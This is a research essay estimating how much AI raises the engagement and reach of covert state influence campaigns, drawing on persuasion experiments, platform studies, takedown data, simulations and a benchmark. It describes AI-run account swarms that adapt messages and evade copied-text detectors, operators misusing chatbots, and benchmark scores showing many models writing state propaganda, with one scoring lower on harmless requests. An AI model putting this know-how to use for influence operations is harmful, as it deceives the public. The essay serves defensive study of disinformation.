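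Two Six selects accounts by their behaviour and politics, so its method doesn't need to detect AI. The method leaves out accounts created to spread a single story and accounts that discuss only another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine. It would therefore miss many of the Internet Research Agency's American personas, which were among the most successful accounts in the Twitter archive.

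As with the takedown data, success can also attract investigators. A video as well made as the Talarico one would probably have gone unnoticed with 200 views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy mention leaked documents in which GoLaxy, a Chinese company, claimed to use AI to profile individual users and write messages for them, but the two researchers had not seen convincing evidence of a large campaign that worked this way. The company may have exaggerated, the method may have failed, or such a campaign may have gone undetected.

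## Measuring what AI text and images add to each post

DC Weekly's operators changed much more than the wording when they adopted AI, so the site's history can't isolate the effect of the new wording. Experiments can isolate it by showing similar people either a human-written or an AI-written version of the same message. Most of these experiments measure persuasion, meaning whether people agree with the message after reading it. The results don't apply directly to engagement, because readers can change their minds without reacting publicly.

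### Articles written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how well GPT-3 could persuade, led by Josh Goldstein, who also co-wrote the 2023 forecast about language models and propaganda. The researchers started with six real articles from covert, probably state-aligned campaigns in Iran and Russia. One article, for example, claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. The researchers had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic.

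In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and said whether they agreed with the main claims. For the other four topics, people rated the claims without reading anything, which provided a baseline.

| What people had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
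| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with instructions in better English | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, with better instructions and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

The original propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's unedited articles raised it by 19, or 83 per cent as much. A little human help, either discarding two articles or improving the instructions, narrowed the gap enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

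The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The researchers used the survey results to pick the best article on each topic, and an operator would have to test the articles on readers first to do the same. The best of three articles will usually beat a single one, even if the same person wrote all four. The human articles were also easy to beat. They contained typos, and only 52 per cent of readers thought they were well written. Newer models write far better than GPT-3, although the DC Weekly survey, with a 2023 model, had a similar result.

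As in the DC Weekly survey, participants did not have to find or open the articles themselves. On a real platform, roughly,

people persuaded = people who see the link × share who read the article × change in agreement among readers

Suppose 10,000 people see a link to an article and 1 per cent of them read it (both figures are invented). At the survey's rates, the original would persuade 23 people and the GPT-3 version 19. If 2 per cent read it, both numbers would double, a far larger change than the one from switching writers.

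### Conversations with AI

Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models set up to change their minds. On a 100-point scale, a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.9 points (41 per cent) more than a 200-word message from the same model. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points (52 per cent). The written messages alone must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points.

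The 2025 experiments also tested personalised arguments, a common fear about AI persuasion. Giving the models information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence was much more persuasive, although the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the top performers in an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and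 AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The source of this advantage matters for social media posts. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

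A 280-character post has room for only about 40 or 50 words, so AI mostly can't use what made it more persuasive than expert debaters in long conversations. AI could still write better posts than a campaign's usual staff, who aren't expert debaters, but those results don't show how much better.

AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect. In a separate test, people who could give away any part of a £1 bonus donated about 15 pence more to Save the Children after talking to AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

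These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, with people who had signed up for a paid study. In a feed, a post competes with everything else on the screen, and the reader can scroll past it after half a second. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness. Their AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the elite debaters, whereas the most-viewed of Rybar's six AI-written tweets got about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed.

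The experiments are more relevant to fake personas that chat with people one at a time. Such a persona might change opinions without attracting likes, and it could use the long, fast replies that gave AI its advantage. But it would first have to find people willing to talk about politics with a stranger for 14 minutes without pay.

### Likes for AI-written text

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, came closer to the conditions of a feed. In two experiments with 1,300 Americans, each person saw six posts in the style of X. Each post was an appeal of up to 280 characters for a real cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half, with no labels to show which were which. Participants could press "Like", "Neutral" or "Dislike" on each post, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves.

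| Human writers | Likes minus dislikes per 100 viewers, AI posts | Same, human posts | Share of bonus given per AI post | Same, per human post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students trained in behavioural science | 64 | 54 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| Members of the public, with prizes for the best posts | about 60 | about 39 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

Both experiments used the same AI posts, but AI's lead in likes roughly doubled in the second, mainly because the human posts did worse. An estimate of what AI adds therefore depends heavily on the writer it replaces. None of the writers in these experiments was a professional fundraiser, and a state campaign might employ a skilled native speaker or someone paid by the post to write in a second language.

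Liking a post and giving money were only weakly correlated (0.26 and 0.31), and AI's lead was much smaller for donations than for likes. A researcher who had only the likes would have correctly identified which kind of post raised more money but overestimated the difference.

Tailoring AI posts to the reader did little to increase likes and could reduce them. In the second experiment, AI posts for a general audience scored 65 and those tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion scored 68, a difference within the margin of error. AI posts tailored to a different sort of person scored 46. Tailoring could therefore hurt an operator who misjudges the audience more than it would help one who judges it correctly.

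Participants had to respond to every post, so the experiment measured how people react to a post once they have read it, but not whether they would have stopped scrolling to read it. The topic was also cancer research, which few people oppose, and a partisan post might get a very different response.

Evidence from real platforms is less consistent. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used a detection program to find AI-written text in 51 Reddit communities from 2022 to 2024, then compared the scores (upvotes minus downvotes) of AI and human text from the same community and month. AI text scored about as well as human text, and in a few cases better. But on the blogging platform Medium, *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found that apparently AI-written articles averaged 69 likes and 4.2 comments, compared with 128 likes and 7.4 comments for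 other articles. The gap appeared both among authors with few followers and among those with many.

Neither result isolates the effect of AI. Medium authors who publish machine-written articles may put less effort into choosing a subject, and their articles might have done poorly anyway. Detection programs also miss the best-disguised text. La Cava and colleagues counted a text as AI-written only if it had at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) and a very high detector score. Some carefully edited AI comments probably ended up in the human group, which would make the two groups look more alike. The AI group would also over-represent prose that sounds like a chatbot, which readers may dislike. Very little of the AI-written text was political, and in the Reddit community for US politics, AI-written comments never exceeded 1.3 per cent of the total.

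AI can also raise engagement without improving a post. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) gave people AI writing tools on an experimental social network with 680 participants. Engagement rose, but participants thought less of the discussion's quality. The instructions for the tools included encouraging people to like and comment, which may explain part of the increase.

### AI images on X and Instagram

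Two large field studies of AI images appear to contradict each other. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025. Every post had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X displays once raters with different views find it helpful. The researchers used a language model to identify AI-generated posts from the text of these notes. It identified 6,024, of which 87 per cent contained an image or video.

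| Outcome | AI-generated compared with other misinformation | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions (views) | +40% | +12% |
| Reposts | +17% | +16% |
| Likes | +48% | +19% |

The controls covered the account (including its followers, age and verification), the type of media, the month, and the post's topic, sentiment, believability and harmfulness. AI-generated posts came from accounts with fewer followers on average, about 596,000 compared with 882,000, so audience size does not explain their lead.

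Some of these controls may remove part of AI's effect. For example, AI-generated posts were almost twice as likely to be about entertainment. If AI made it possible to create an entertaining picture, the additional likes are part of AI's effect, but controlling for topic removes some of them. The controls also don't account for other differences, such as who follows each account and how much effort its owner put into the post. The figures after controls could therefore be too low or too high as estimates of a content effect.

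Views explain much of the raw difference. AI-generated posts had 48 per cent more likes but also 40 per cent more views. Per view, they had only about 5 per cent more likes, and 17 per cent fewer reposts. X's ranking system may have shown these posts to more people because they did well with the first viewers, so the extra views weren't necessarily luck.

The sample is also far from typical. Its posts averaged about two million views and 10,000 likes each, while most tweets in the takedown datasets had no likes at all. A post gets a Community Note only if somebody notices it and thinks it worth correcting, which can create an apparent difference between AI posts and other misleading posts even if they perform identically. Suppose that in both groups, 900 of every 1,000 posts get 1,000 views and the other 100 get 100,000. Users write notes for all the popular posts, half of the unpopular ordinary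 ones and a quarter of the unpopular AI ones. The AI posts in the sample would then average about 31,500 views and the others 19,000, a gap of 66 per cent. The bias could also run the other way if users are especially keen to correct AI fakes.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Meme Is the Message*, collected 239,526 Instagram images about the US presidential election from April to August 2024. They used OpenAI's detection tool to find AI-generated images, about 5 per cent of the total, and a language model to find memes. With followers and topics held constant, AI-generated images had fewer likes and comments than other images, while memes had more, by about 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations.

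The combination did better than the two separate results would suggest. The model was, in simplified form,

ln(likes) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × meme + *d* × (AI and meme) + *f* × followers

Here *b* was negative, while *c* and *d* were positive. Using AI for a meme changes its predicted log likes by *b* + *d*, so AI memes are predicted to get more likes than memes made without AI only if *d* is larger than the size of *b*. Chang and colleagues call the result a "synergistic boost" for AI memes, but a positive *d* shows only that AI reduced likes less in memes than in other images, or possibly increased them. About 85 per cent of the memes were made without AI.

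The labels were also uncertain. Two assistants checked 500 images by hand and found that the automatic labels were right 85 to 92 per cent of the time. That is a high error rate for a category that includes only one image in 20. Random mistakes would usually make the difference between AI and other images look smaller than it was.

### How both results could be true

The studies compared AI images with different things. The X study used other misleading posts, 30 per cent of which had no picture or video. The Instagram study used any image about the election, including news photographs from outlets with millions of followers. If AI images averaged 100 likes, other misleading posts 70 and election images in general 150, the same AI images would get more likes than the comparison group in the first study and fewer in the second.

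The Instagram study also included images that hardly anyone noticed, whereas the X study included only those that had drawn enough attention to receive a Community Note. Many AI images on Instagram may have been forgettable illustrations that nobody would bother to correct, while those in the X sample had already fooled, amused or annoyed many people.

To measure uplift, an AI image should be compared with the image the campaign would otherwise have used. An operator illustrating a false story might otherwise use an old photograph out of context, which makes the X study more relevant. A fake American persona posting about the election competes with real Americans' memes, as in the Instagram study. Neither dataset identifies state campaigns, so applying the percentages directly to a state campaign would be a guess.

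### AI images on Facebook pages

Some AI images on Facebook have drawn between 805,000 and 1.4 million engagements each, according to the preprint *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024). DiResta and Goldstein studied pages that posted AI images without a label. Common subjects included houses and cabins, children, wood carvings and Jesus. Facebook's feed recommended such images to people who did not follow the pages, and they suspect this accounts for part of the engagement.

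These pages show that an AI image can succeed on a scale that almost no state campaign has matched. They don't show that AI was the reason, because the researchers looked for pages that used AI images and highlighted very popular examples, without comparing them with similar pages that used photographs. A photograph of a pretty cabin might have done as well. The low cost of AI images may have mattered more, since it let an owner try a new cabin every day.

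The operators seemed to want money or attention rather than political influence. A state could use similar pictures to collect followers and introduce politics later, but those followers might ignore the political posts, as with repurposed accounts. Likes on the cabin pictures would therefore poorly predict engagement with the political posts.

### Predicted spread

An operator might also use AI to adapt each post to a particular audience. *From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that rewrites posts, including their images, to help them spread further within a chosen group. Its output scored 16.5 per cent higher than the original posts for an audience of film fans and 40.7 per cent higher for people interested in SpaceX. The best rival system's gains were 4.5 and 12 per cent.

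The percentages are changes in a computer model's prediction of how likely users are to share a post. Nobody published the posts, so there were no actual reposts to count. The system also chose its final version using the same score that the researchers then used to evaluate it. If the model overrates some kinds of posts, the system will tend to choose them, and the predicted gain will exceed the real one. Testing the posts on real users, or at least on a second model that the system had not used, would show how much of the gain remains.

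Lei and colleagues asked 50 film fans on X to choose between pairs of posts, and on average they preferred the new system's version 64 per cent of the time. This is independent evidence that people noticed an improvement. But both posts came from AI systems, so the result doesn't compare AI with human writers. Participants also had to choose one post even if they would have shared neither. Someone who would share only one in 1,000 of the new system's posts and one in 2,000 of the other's might still prefer the new system's post in most pairs.

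GPT-5 wrote the 40 test advertisements, which were for services such as insurance. The rewritten versions were less similar in content to the originals than the rival systems' versions were, averaging 0.78 compared with about 0.86. This may not matter for an advertisement that still names the product, but a propagandist who wants people to believe a specific claim could end up with a popular post that no longer makes that claim clearly.

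### An experiment that would isolate the content effect

The missing evidence is a randomised test on a real platform. Researchers would take a set of messages, prepare a human-written and an AI-written version of each, and pair accounts with similar followers, age, language and past engagement. A coin toss would decide which account in each pair published which version, and both would post at the same time. Averaged over many messages, the content effect would be

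content effect = mean external engagement of AI versions − mean external engagement of human versions

With random assignment, neither version would systematically get the better accounts. The accounts should have few followers in common, because someone who had already seen one version might ignore the other.

To estimate uplift, researchers would need to compare AI text with the sort of text that a campaign's own staff produce, and old takedown datasets contain millions of examples. Comparing it with polished professional prose would instead show whether AI can beat a good writer. Researchers would also have to decide whether AI should only reword the message or choose the argument as well, because an experiment that only allowed rewording would miss any benefit from better arguments.

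Such a test would have to be large. Suppose that 16 per cent of human-written posts get at least one like, as in the 2022 midterm networks, and that AI raises this to 17.6 per cent, an improvement of a tenth. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of posts needed for each version is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

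where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. This gives about 8,600 posts per version, which is feasible. But uplift depends on mean engagement, and rare hits make the mean very hard to estimate. In the Russia-linked tweets that Feehan analysed, likes averaged 13 with a standard deviation of 606. Detecting a 10 per cent increase in that mean would take about 3.4 million posts per version, or more in total than all the original tweets in the Internet Research Agency's archive. Adjusting for each account's usual engagement would reduce the number somewhat. A realistic experiment could therefore show whether AI helps more posts get a response, but would probably leave its effect on the biggest hits unknown.

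Researchers could randomly switch each account between AI and human text, or have each account use one kind throughout. Switching requires fewer posts because it compares each account with itself. If each account used only one kind, the 8,600 posts needed would rise to about 51,000, assuming 100 posts per account and a modest correlation of 0.05 between posts from the same account. But only keeping each account to one kind could show whether AI helps an account gain followers over several months, because with switching, followers attracted by a successful AI post would also like the account's human-written posts.

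### Ethical limits and safer substitutes

A fully realistic experiment would require researchers to run a covert influence campaign. They would deceive people who had not agreed to take part, possibly about an election, and break the platform's rules on fake accounts. The better a post did, the more people it would mislead, and the researchers could not find and debrief everyone who saw a repost. Publishing the results would also show propagandists which messages had worked.

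Goldstein and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem, because their survey showed people real propaganda. All participants had consented, and the researchers told them afterwards where the articles came from and that they might contain false information. Stanford's ethics board reviewed the risk to participants, and a separate board considered the risk to society. The researchers argued that propagandists already knew what language models could do. Someone who came across a post on X would have none of these protections.

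A simulated feed avoids most of the harm. Caffier and colleagues used real charities, paid out the donations and explained the study at the end. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes a way to keep the message nearly constant. The researchers made 48 AI-altered versions of six LinkedIn posts from before 2020, when few people could have used AI to write them. Participants rated posts in a mock feed without knowing that the study concerned AI. A similar study of engagement would let people scroll freely and record where they stopped, instead of asking them to judge every post. It still could not reproduce reposting through a real network.

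Charities, public health agencies and news outlets could run the randomised test openly on their own accounts, with accurate messages. The test would then involve real followers, real likes and a platform's actual ranking system. The results would apply less well to fake personas, because readers would know who was speaking. The organisations would also need to avoid advertising tools that choose the audience for each version, because a tool that showed the AI version to the people most likely to respond to it would make the two audiences less comparable.

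X's Community Notes offer another comparison on live posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) covers 814 posts that had both an AI-written note and at least one human-written note. Because the notes correct the same post, their subject and potential readers are largely the same. Comparing all AI notes with all human ones would be less fair, since the posts that had AI notes were about five times as likely to involve conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Raters judge whether a note is helpful, but people like posts for many other reasons, so a note rated more helpful might not have received more likes as a post.

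## Combining the evidence into an estimate of uplift

An estimate of uplift compares a campaign that uses AI with what the state would have done without it, so it starts with a description of both. Suppose a state employs ten writers and uses AI to run fake American accounts on X. Without AI, it might keep the same ten writers or divide the same budget differently between writing and advertising. It might also never have started the campaign, if the idea was attractive only because AI made text cheap to produce. In that case, everything the campaign achieves is uplift, which can't be expressed as a ratio because the baseline is zero.

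The estimate also needs an outcome to measure. For fake accounts, external engagement over a fixed period, such as three months, is a reasonable choice. According to Bot Mutiny, the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines used ChatGPT and placed almost 100 articles under fake names. A better measure for that operation is the number of articles that editors accepted, or the number of people who read them.

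### The formula and an example

The volume ratio *v* is the number of posts with AI divided by the number without it. The volume elasticity *e* measures how strongly total external engagement responds to extra posts. The per-post ratio *q* is the engagement an AI-assisted post gets, divided by what the post it replaces would have got from the same account at the same time. If *e* is constant over the whole increase in volume,

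uplift ratio = *v*^*e* × *q*

As an illustration, suppose that *v* is 2 and *q* is 1.17. The value of *v* is based on DC Weekly, which published 2.4 times as many articles after it adopted AI, an increase that ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* rounds to a doubling. The value of *q* matches the 17 per cent more reposts that AI-generated misinformation received on X. The first figure comes from a news site and the second from unusually popular posts, and nobody has observed both in one campaign.

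| Volume elasticity | *q* = 1.17 | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When *q* is below 1, AI makes each post less engaging but can still raise the total, provided that

*e* > −ln *q* / ln *v*

If *q* is 0.8, an operator who doubles output gains only if *e* is above 0.32. If AI had caused the whole gap in likes between apparently AI-written and other articles on Medium, *q* would be 0.54, and *e* would have to be above 0.89.

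Engagement per post can be misleading here. With *e* at 0.5 and *q* at 1.17, each post is better than the one it replaced and total engagement rises by 65 per cent, but mean engagement per post falls by 17 per cent because the audience spreads its attention over twice as many posts. Someone who looked only at the mean would wrongly conclude that AI had made the posts worse.

The volume ratio can also be below 1. If AI caused the accounts that Two Six Technologies followed on X to roughly halve their posting, *v* is 0.5, and with the same *e* and *q* the uplift ratio is 0.83. The formula leaves out any benefit from accounts surviving longer, better personas attracting followers, or the operator buying followers with money saved on writing. Adding a factor for audience growth could account for these benefits, but there is no good estimate of its size.

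The inputs also have to describe the same way of working. An operator can double output by publishing unchecked AI text, or raise quality by having the same staff edit it carefully. An estimate that takes *v* from the first approach and *q* from the second may describe a campaign that isn't possible.

### From a ratio to a number of reactions

| Uplift ratio | Added to a baseline of 100 reactions | Added to a baseline of 1,000,000 |
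|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | 17 | 170,000 |
| 1.65 | 65 | 650,000 |
| 2.34 | 134 | 1,340,000 |

A baseline of 100 is probably too high for the part of the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI found. Its posts on X and on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artwork, typically had no engagement, and its most viewed picture on Pixiv had 108 views. A baseline of a million is close to the minimum number of likes that Follow Back Resistance, the most successful of the 2022 midterm networks, could have received from outsiders.

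Writing more posts would hardly turn the small campaign into the large one. If *e* is 0.5 and *q* is 1.17, going from 100 reactions to a million would take about 73 million times as many posts. Even if *e* were 1, it would take about 8,500 times as many.

Small gains per operator can still matter if there are many operators. A thousand operators who each gain 134 reactions gain 134,000 in total, so the effect of the new propagandists that AI is forecast to draw in deserves a separate estimate.

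### Whether takedown data can supply the inputs

The closest thing to an estimate of *e* is the slope between posts and viewers for the networks that Meta removed around the 2020 election. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5, so if *v* is 2 and *q* is 1.17, the uplift ratio could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.3.

Twitter's archive dates every post, so gaps in posting on public holidays could give a better estimate of short-run *e*. But that estimate would apply to Twitter as it was then, and X's current ranking system may treat extra posts differently.

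The archive doesn't allow a direct estimate of *q*, because its last release came a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. An indirect estimate would multiply the effect of some feature on engagement by the amount AI changes that feature. In Feehan's study of Russia-linked tweets, a fairness score one standard deviation higher was associated with a value of (retweets + 1) about 7 per cent higher. If that association were causal, and if AI could raise every tweet's score by one standard deviation, *q* would be about 1.07. Ferrara's placebo test gives good reason to doubt that the association is causal.

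### The objection that past campaigns are a poor guide

People wrote or copied nearly all the posts in Twitter's archive, and in the seven campaigns that Ferrara studied, operators mostly followed scripts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could remove the limits on human operators. They use the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, to illustrate that human staff can't cheaply post around the clock, keep thousands of identities consistent or try many versions of a message.

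They define a "swarm" as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, share a goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. A swarm could identify the communities on a platform, join them gradually, and answer people individually. It could vary its wording enough to escape detectors that look for copied text. It could also run "millions of micro-A/B tests", each comparing two versions of a message, and spread the better one.

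If they are right, old data are the wrong source for every input. The value of *q* would rise during a campaign as the accounts learned what worked. The elasticity could also be higher, because extra posts would go to new communities instead of the same followers.

Some of the components already work in tests. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran four small language models on ordinary hardware, gave them eight political personas, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. The choice of persona affected the 11,520 replies more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer another person's argument, their replies kept closer to the assigned ideology and were more often extreme.

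This is a test of acting ability. A version of Qwen, one of the four models, graded all the text, including its own, and no human judged the replies. Each persona wrote one short reply at a time, so the results don't show that it could keep a relationship going for months or attract followers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks in Africa, finds that memory, adaptive planning and stable personas are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are widely deployed.

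### The reply from audience and platform limits

A swarm still can't learn what works until people react to its posts. Detecting a 10 per cent rise in the share of posts with a like, from 16 to 17.6 per cent, takes about 8,600 posts per version, so a million tests of two versions each would take about 17 billion posts. Detecting a doubling, from 16 to 32 per cent, would take only about 110 posts per version. A swarm would therefore probably find any large improvements quickly and smaller ones slowly.

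To get around this shortage of feedback, operators could test messages by counting views, which they can buy cheaply through advertisements, or by using a model to predict reactions. But a message that does well on either test may not get more likes.

Platforms also impose limits, since they choose which posts to recommend and which accounts to suspend. Schroeder and colleagues say that the harms they describe depend on how platforms rank and moderate content. They also expect that if AI posts fill people's feeds, users and ranking systems may rely more on follower counts, verification and existing fame. That would hurt a swarm of new accounts most, and it would lower *e* for everyone as more operators adopted AI.

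The two views lead to different predictions about accounts that adapt and converse. If the swarm view is right, these accounts should gain real followers faster than similar accounts that follow a script, and their engagement per follower should keep rising for months. If audience and platforms are the main limits, early gains should level off, and engagement should still depend on how many followers an account has. Campaigns that reach large audiences would then do so by buying accounts, paying influencers or getting articles past editors.

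The known cases fit the second set of predictions better. Organic reach stayed limited in the AI-assisted campaigns that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the two operations of October 2026 as the first high-impact ones OpenAI has reported, and both relied on news outlets to carry their stories. But none of these campaigns was a swarm of the kind Schroeder and colleagues describe, so they are only weak evidence about what a swarm could do.

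### Ranges instead of single values

The estimate should use ranges for its inputs to account for errors in attribution and differences between platforms. If a fifth of the posts counted after a campaign adopted AI came from another operator, a measured volume ratio of 2 should be 1.6. If AI-written posts got 117 reactions for every 100 on human-written posts, but 10 of the 117 came from undetected campaign accounts, *q* is 1.07 instead of 1.17.

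The range should be wider when a result comes from another platform or measures another type of reaction. Likes and comments gave very different results even for the same Korean YouTube videos, so the value of *q* for reposts on X could differ at least as much from the value for comments on Facebook.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *v* is between 1.5 and 2.4, *e* between 0.2 and 1, and *q* between 0.8 and 1.3. The lowest values together give an uplift ratio of 0.87, and the highest give 3.12. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If every value in each range is equally likely (on a logarithmic scale for *v* and *q*), about nine in ten combinations give a ratio between 1.05 and 2.2, with a median near 1.5.

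Most of that width comes from *e* and *q*. A good experiment on either would improve the estimate much more than counting a campaign's posts more accurately. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, which they often aren't, because wrongly adding another operator's popular posts to the later period would raise both *v* and *q*.

### Comparing campaigns that adopted AI at different times

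One better design would follow a group of similar campaigns as they adopt AI in different months. Campaigns that have not yet adopted it show what would have happened anyway:

uplift ratio = (adopters' engagement after ÷ before) / (others' engagement after ÷ before)

If adopters go from 1,000 reactions a month to 1,800 while the others go from 1,000 to 1,500, the ratio is 1.8 / 1.5, or 1.2. Without the comparison group, the researcher would report 1.8. The study of DC Weekly had no such group.

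However, operators don't adopt AI at random. An operator with a larger budget may buy AI tools and more advertisements in the same month, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the effect of the advertisements. Researchers can check whether adopters were growing faster than non-adopters before they adopted AI. They should also avoid using early adopters as the comparison group for later ones, because the effect on the early adopters may still be growing.

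The design requires knowing when each campaign started using AI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) offers some tools for this, tested on French articles attributed to Storm-1516. It looks for prompts left in the text and for repeated wording, then has language models rewrite the articles to narrow down what kind of model produced them. The rewriting test works because models tend to change text less when a model wrote it. A careful operator's use of AI could still go undetected, which would put the campaign in the comparison group and usually make the effect of AI look too small.

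### Joining platform data to AI companies' records

An AI company knows which texts its model wrote, and a platform knows how many people saw them. OpenAI partly combined the two when it matched the Rybar operator's tweets to view counts on X. It also found that the accounts seemed to post some text that its models had not generated. With complete records from both companies, researchers could compare AI-written and other posts from the same account in the same week, when the audience would be mostly the same.

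Text that didn't come from ChatGPT may still have come from another model. The user behind No Bell, a pro-Russian operation in Africa, asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The comparison would need records from several AI companies, and it would still miss the output of models that operators run on their own computers.

Bans could provide a further test, because the operator loses access to a model on a known date. If the campaign's reach then fell compared with similar campaigns, that would suggest the model had been helping. If nothing changed, the model might have been unimportant, or the operator might have replaced it within a day. Either explanation could also apply to the campaign against Takaichi, which apparently went ahead without ChatGPT.

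Published cases are a poor sample for either test. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company has identified, not as typical misuse. Researchers would need data on every influence campaign the companies disrupted, including those that achieved nothing. Schroeder and colleagues propose a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would hold narrowly defined data of this kind and give approved researchers access in a secure setting.

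### What IO Factory compares

Researchers can simulate a campaign without deceiving real people, and can run it repeatedly while changing one thing. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social platform on which language models play all the users. Schroeder and Cha, who made the argument about swarms, also worked on the study. Each main run had 1,000 operators working for the campaign and an audience of 10,000 "civilians". A manager program sent the operators private instructions, which it adjusted during the run.

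When a civilian encounters a post, a language model acting as a judge rates how relevant and persuasive it is and which way it points. A fixed rule then changes the civilian's opinion, on a scale from 0 to 10:

change = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is the post's persuasiveness, *τ* the civilian's trust in its source, *u* a weight for that civilian, and *r* a discount for seeing the same item again. The researchers set *λ*, the general speed at which opinions move. The direction of the change is *d*, and *γ* is the judge's confidence. With invented values of 0.6 for *p*, 0.5 for *τ*, 0.1 for *λ*, 0.8 for *γ*, −1 for *d*, and 1 for both *u* and *r*, one post lowers the civilian's opinion by 0.024.

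The researchers ran each simulation again with the same civilians but no operators or manager, and calculated

directional lift = ±(change in mean opinion with the campaign − change without it)

with a minus sign when the campaign wanted to lower the opinion. Over 13 pairs of runs, the average lift was 0.132 for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia and 0.336 for distrust of public institutions. All three differences were statistically significant. About half of the civilians had some interaction with an operator.

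These results compare a campaign with no campaign, so they don't isolate the effect of AI. A team of human operators might also have produced a lift of 0.13. To measure uplift, the researchers would need another run in which the operators worked under human limits, with fewer posts, fixed scripts and little time for conversation. If that run produced a lift of 0.10 (an invented figure), AI would have added 0.03.

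Even then, the result would depend on the simulator's rules. Doubling *λ* would double the effect of every exposure, so the size of a lift has no direct meaning outside the simulation. The discount *r* applies only when a civilian sees the same item again, so a hundred different posts making the same argument would all count at full strength. This leaves out some of the fatigue that might lower *e* in a real audience.

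The runs used one model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, both to write the posts and to judge how persuasive they were. If Gemma scores its own style of argument too highly, the lifts are too large. The simulated campaign was also far denser than real ones, with one operator for every ten civilians. In 2020, the 49 networks that Meta removed had about one account for every 60,000 US adults on Facebook. Olejnik and colleagues present their results as measurements within the simulator, not as estimates of real persuasion. For now, the method is mainly useful for showing which assumptions most affect an estimate of uplift.

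### What InfoOps Bench measures

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models will write social media posts for real state campaigns. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It extracts specific claims, selects the ones that would do most harm if people believed them, and leaves out those that a fact-check finds true. Each week it gives 50 claims to 17 models, with four prompts that range from a plain request for a post to a story about being a news influencer.

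Another model judges the answers. The tested model's integrity score is the share of answers in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it more harmful. Scores in July 2026 ranged from 9.3 to 91.0 per cent. The researchers also asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics.

| Model | Integrity score | Compliance with harmless claims |
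|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.7% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.4% | 96% |
| Ministral 14B | 9.3% | 96% |

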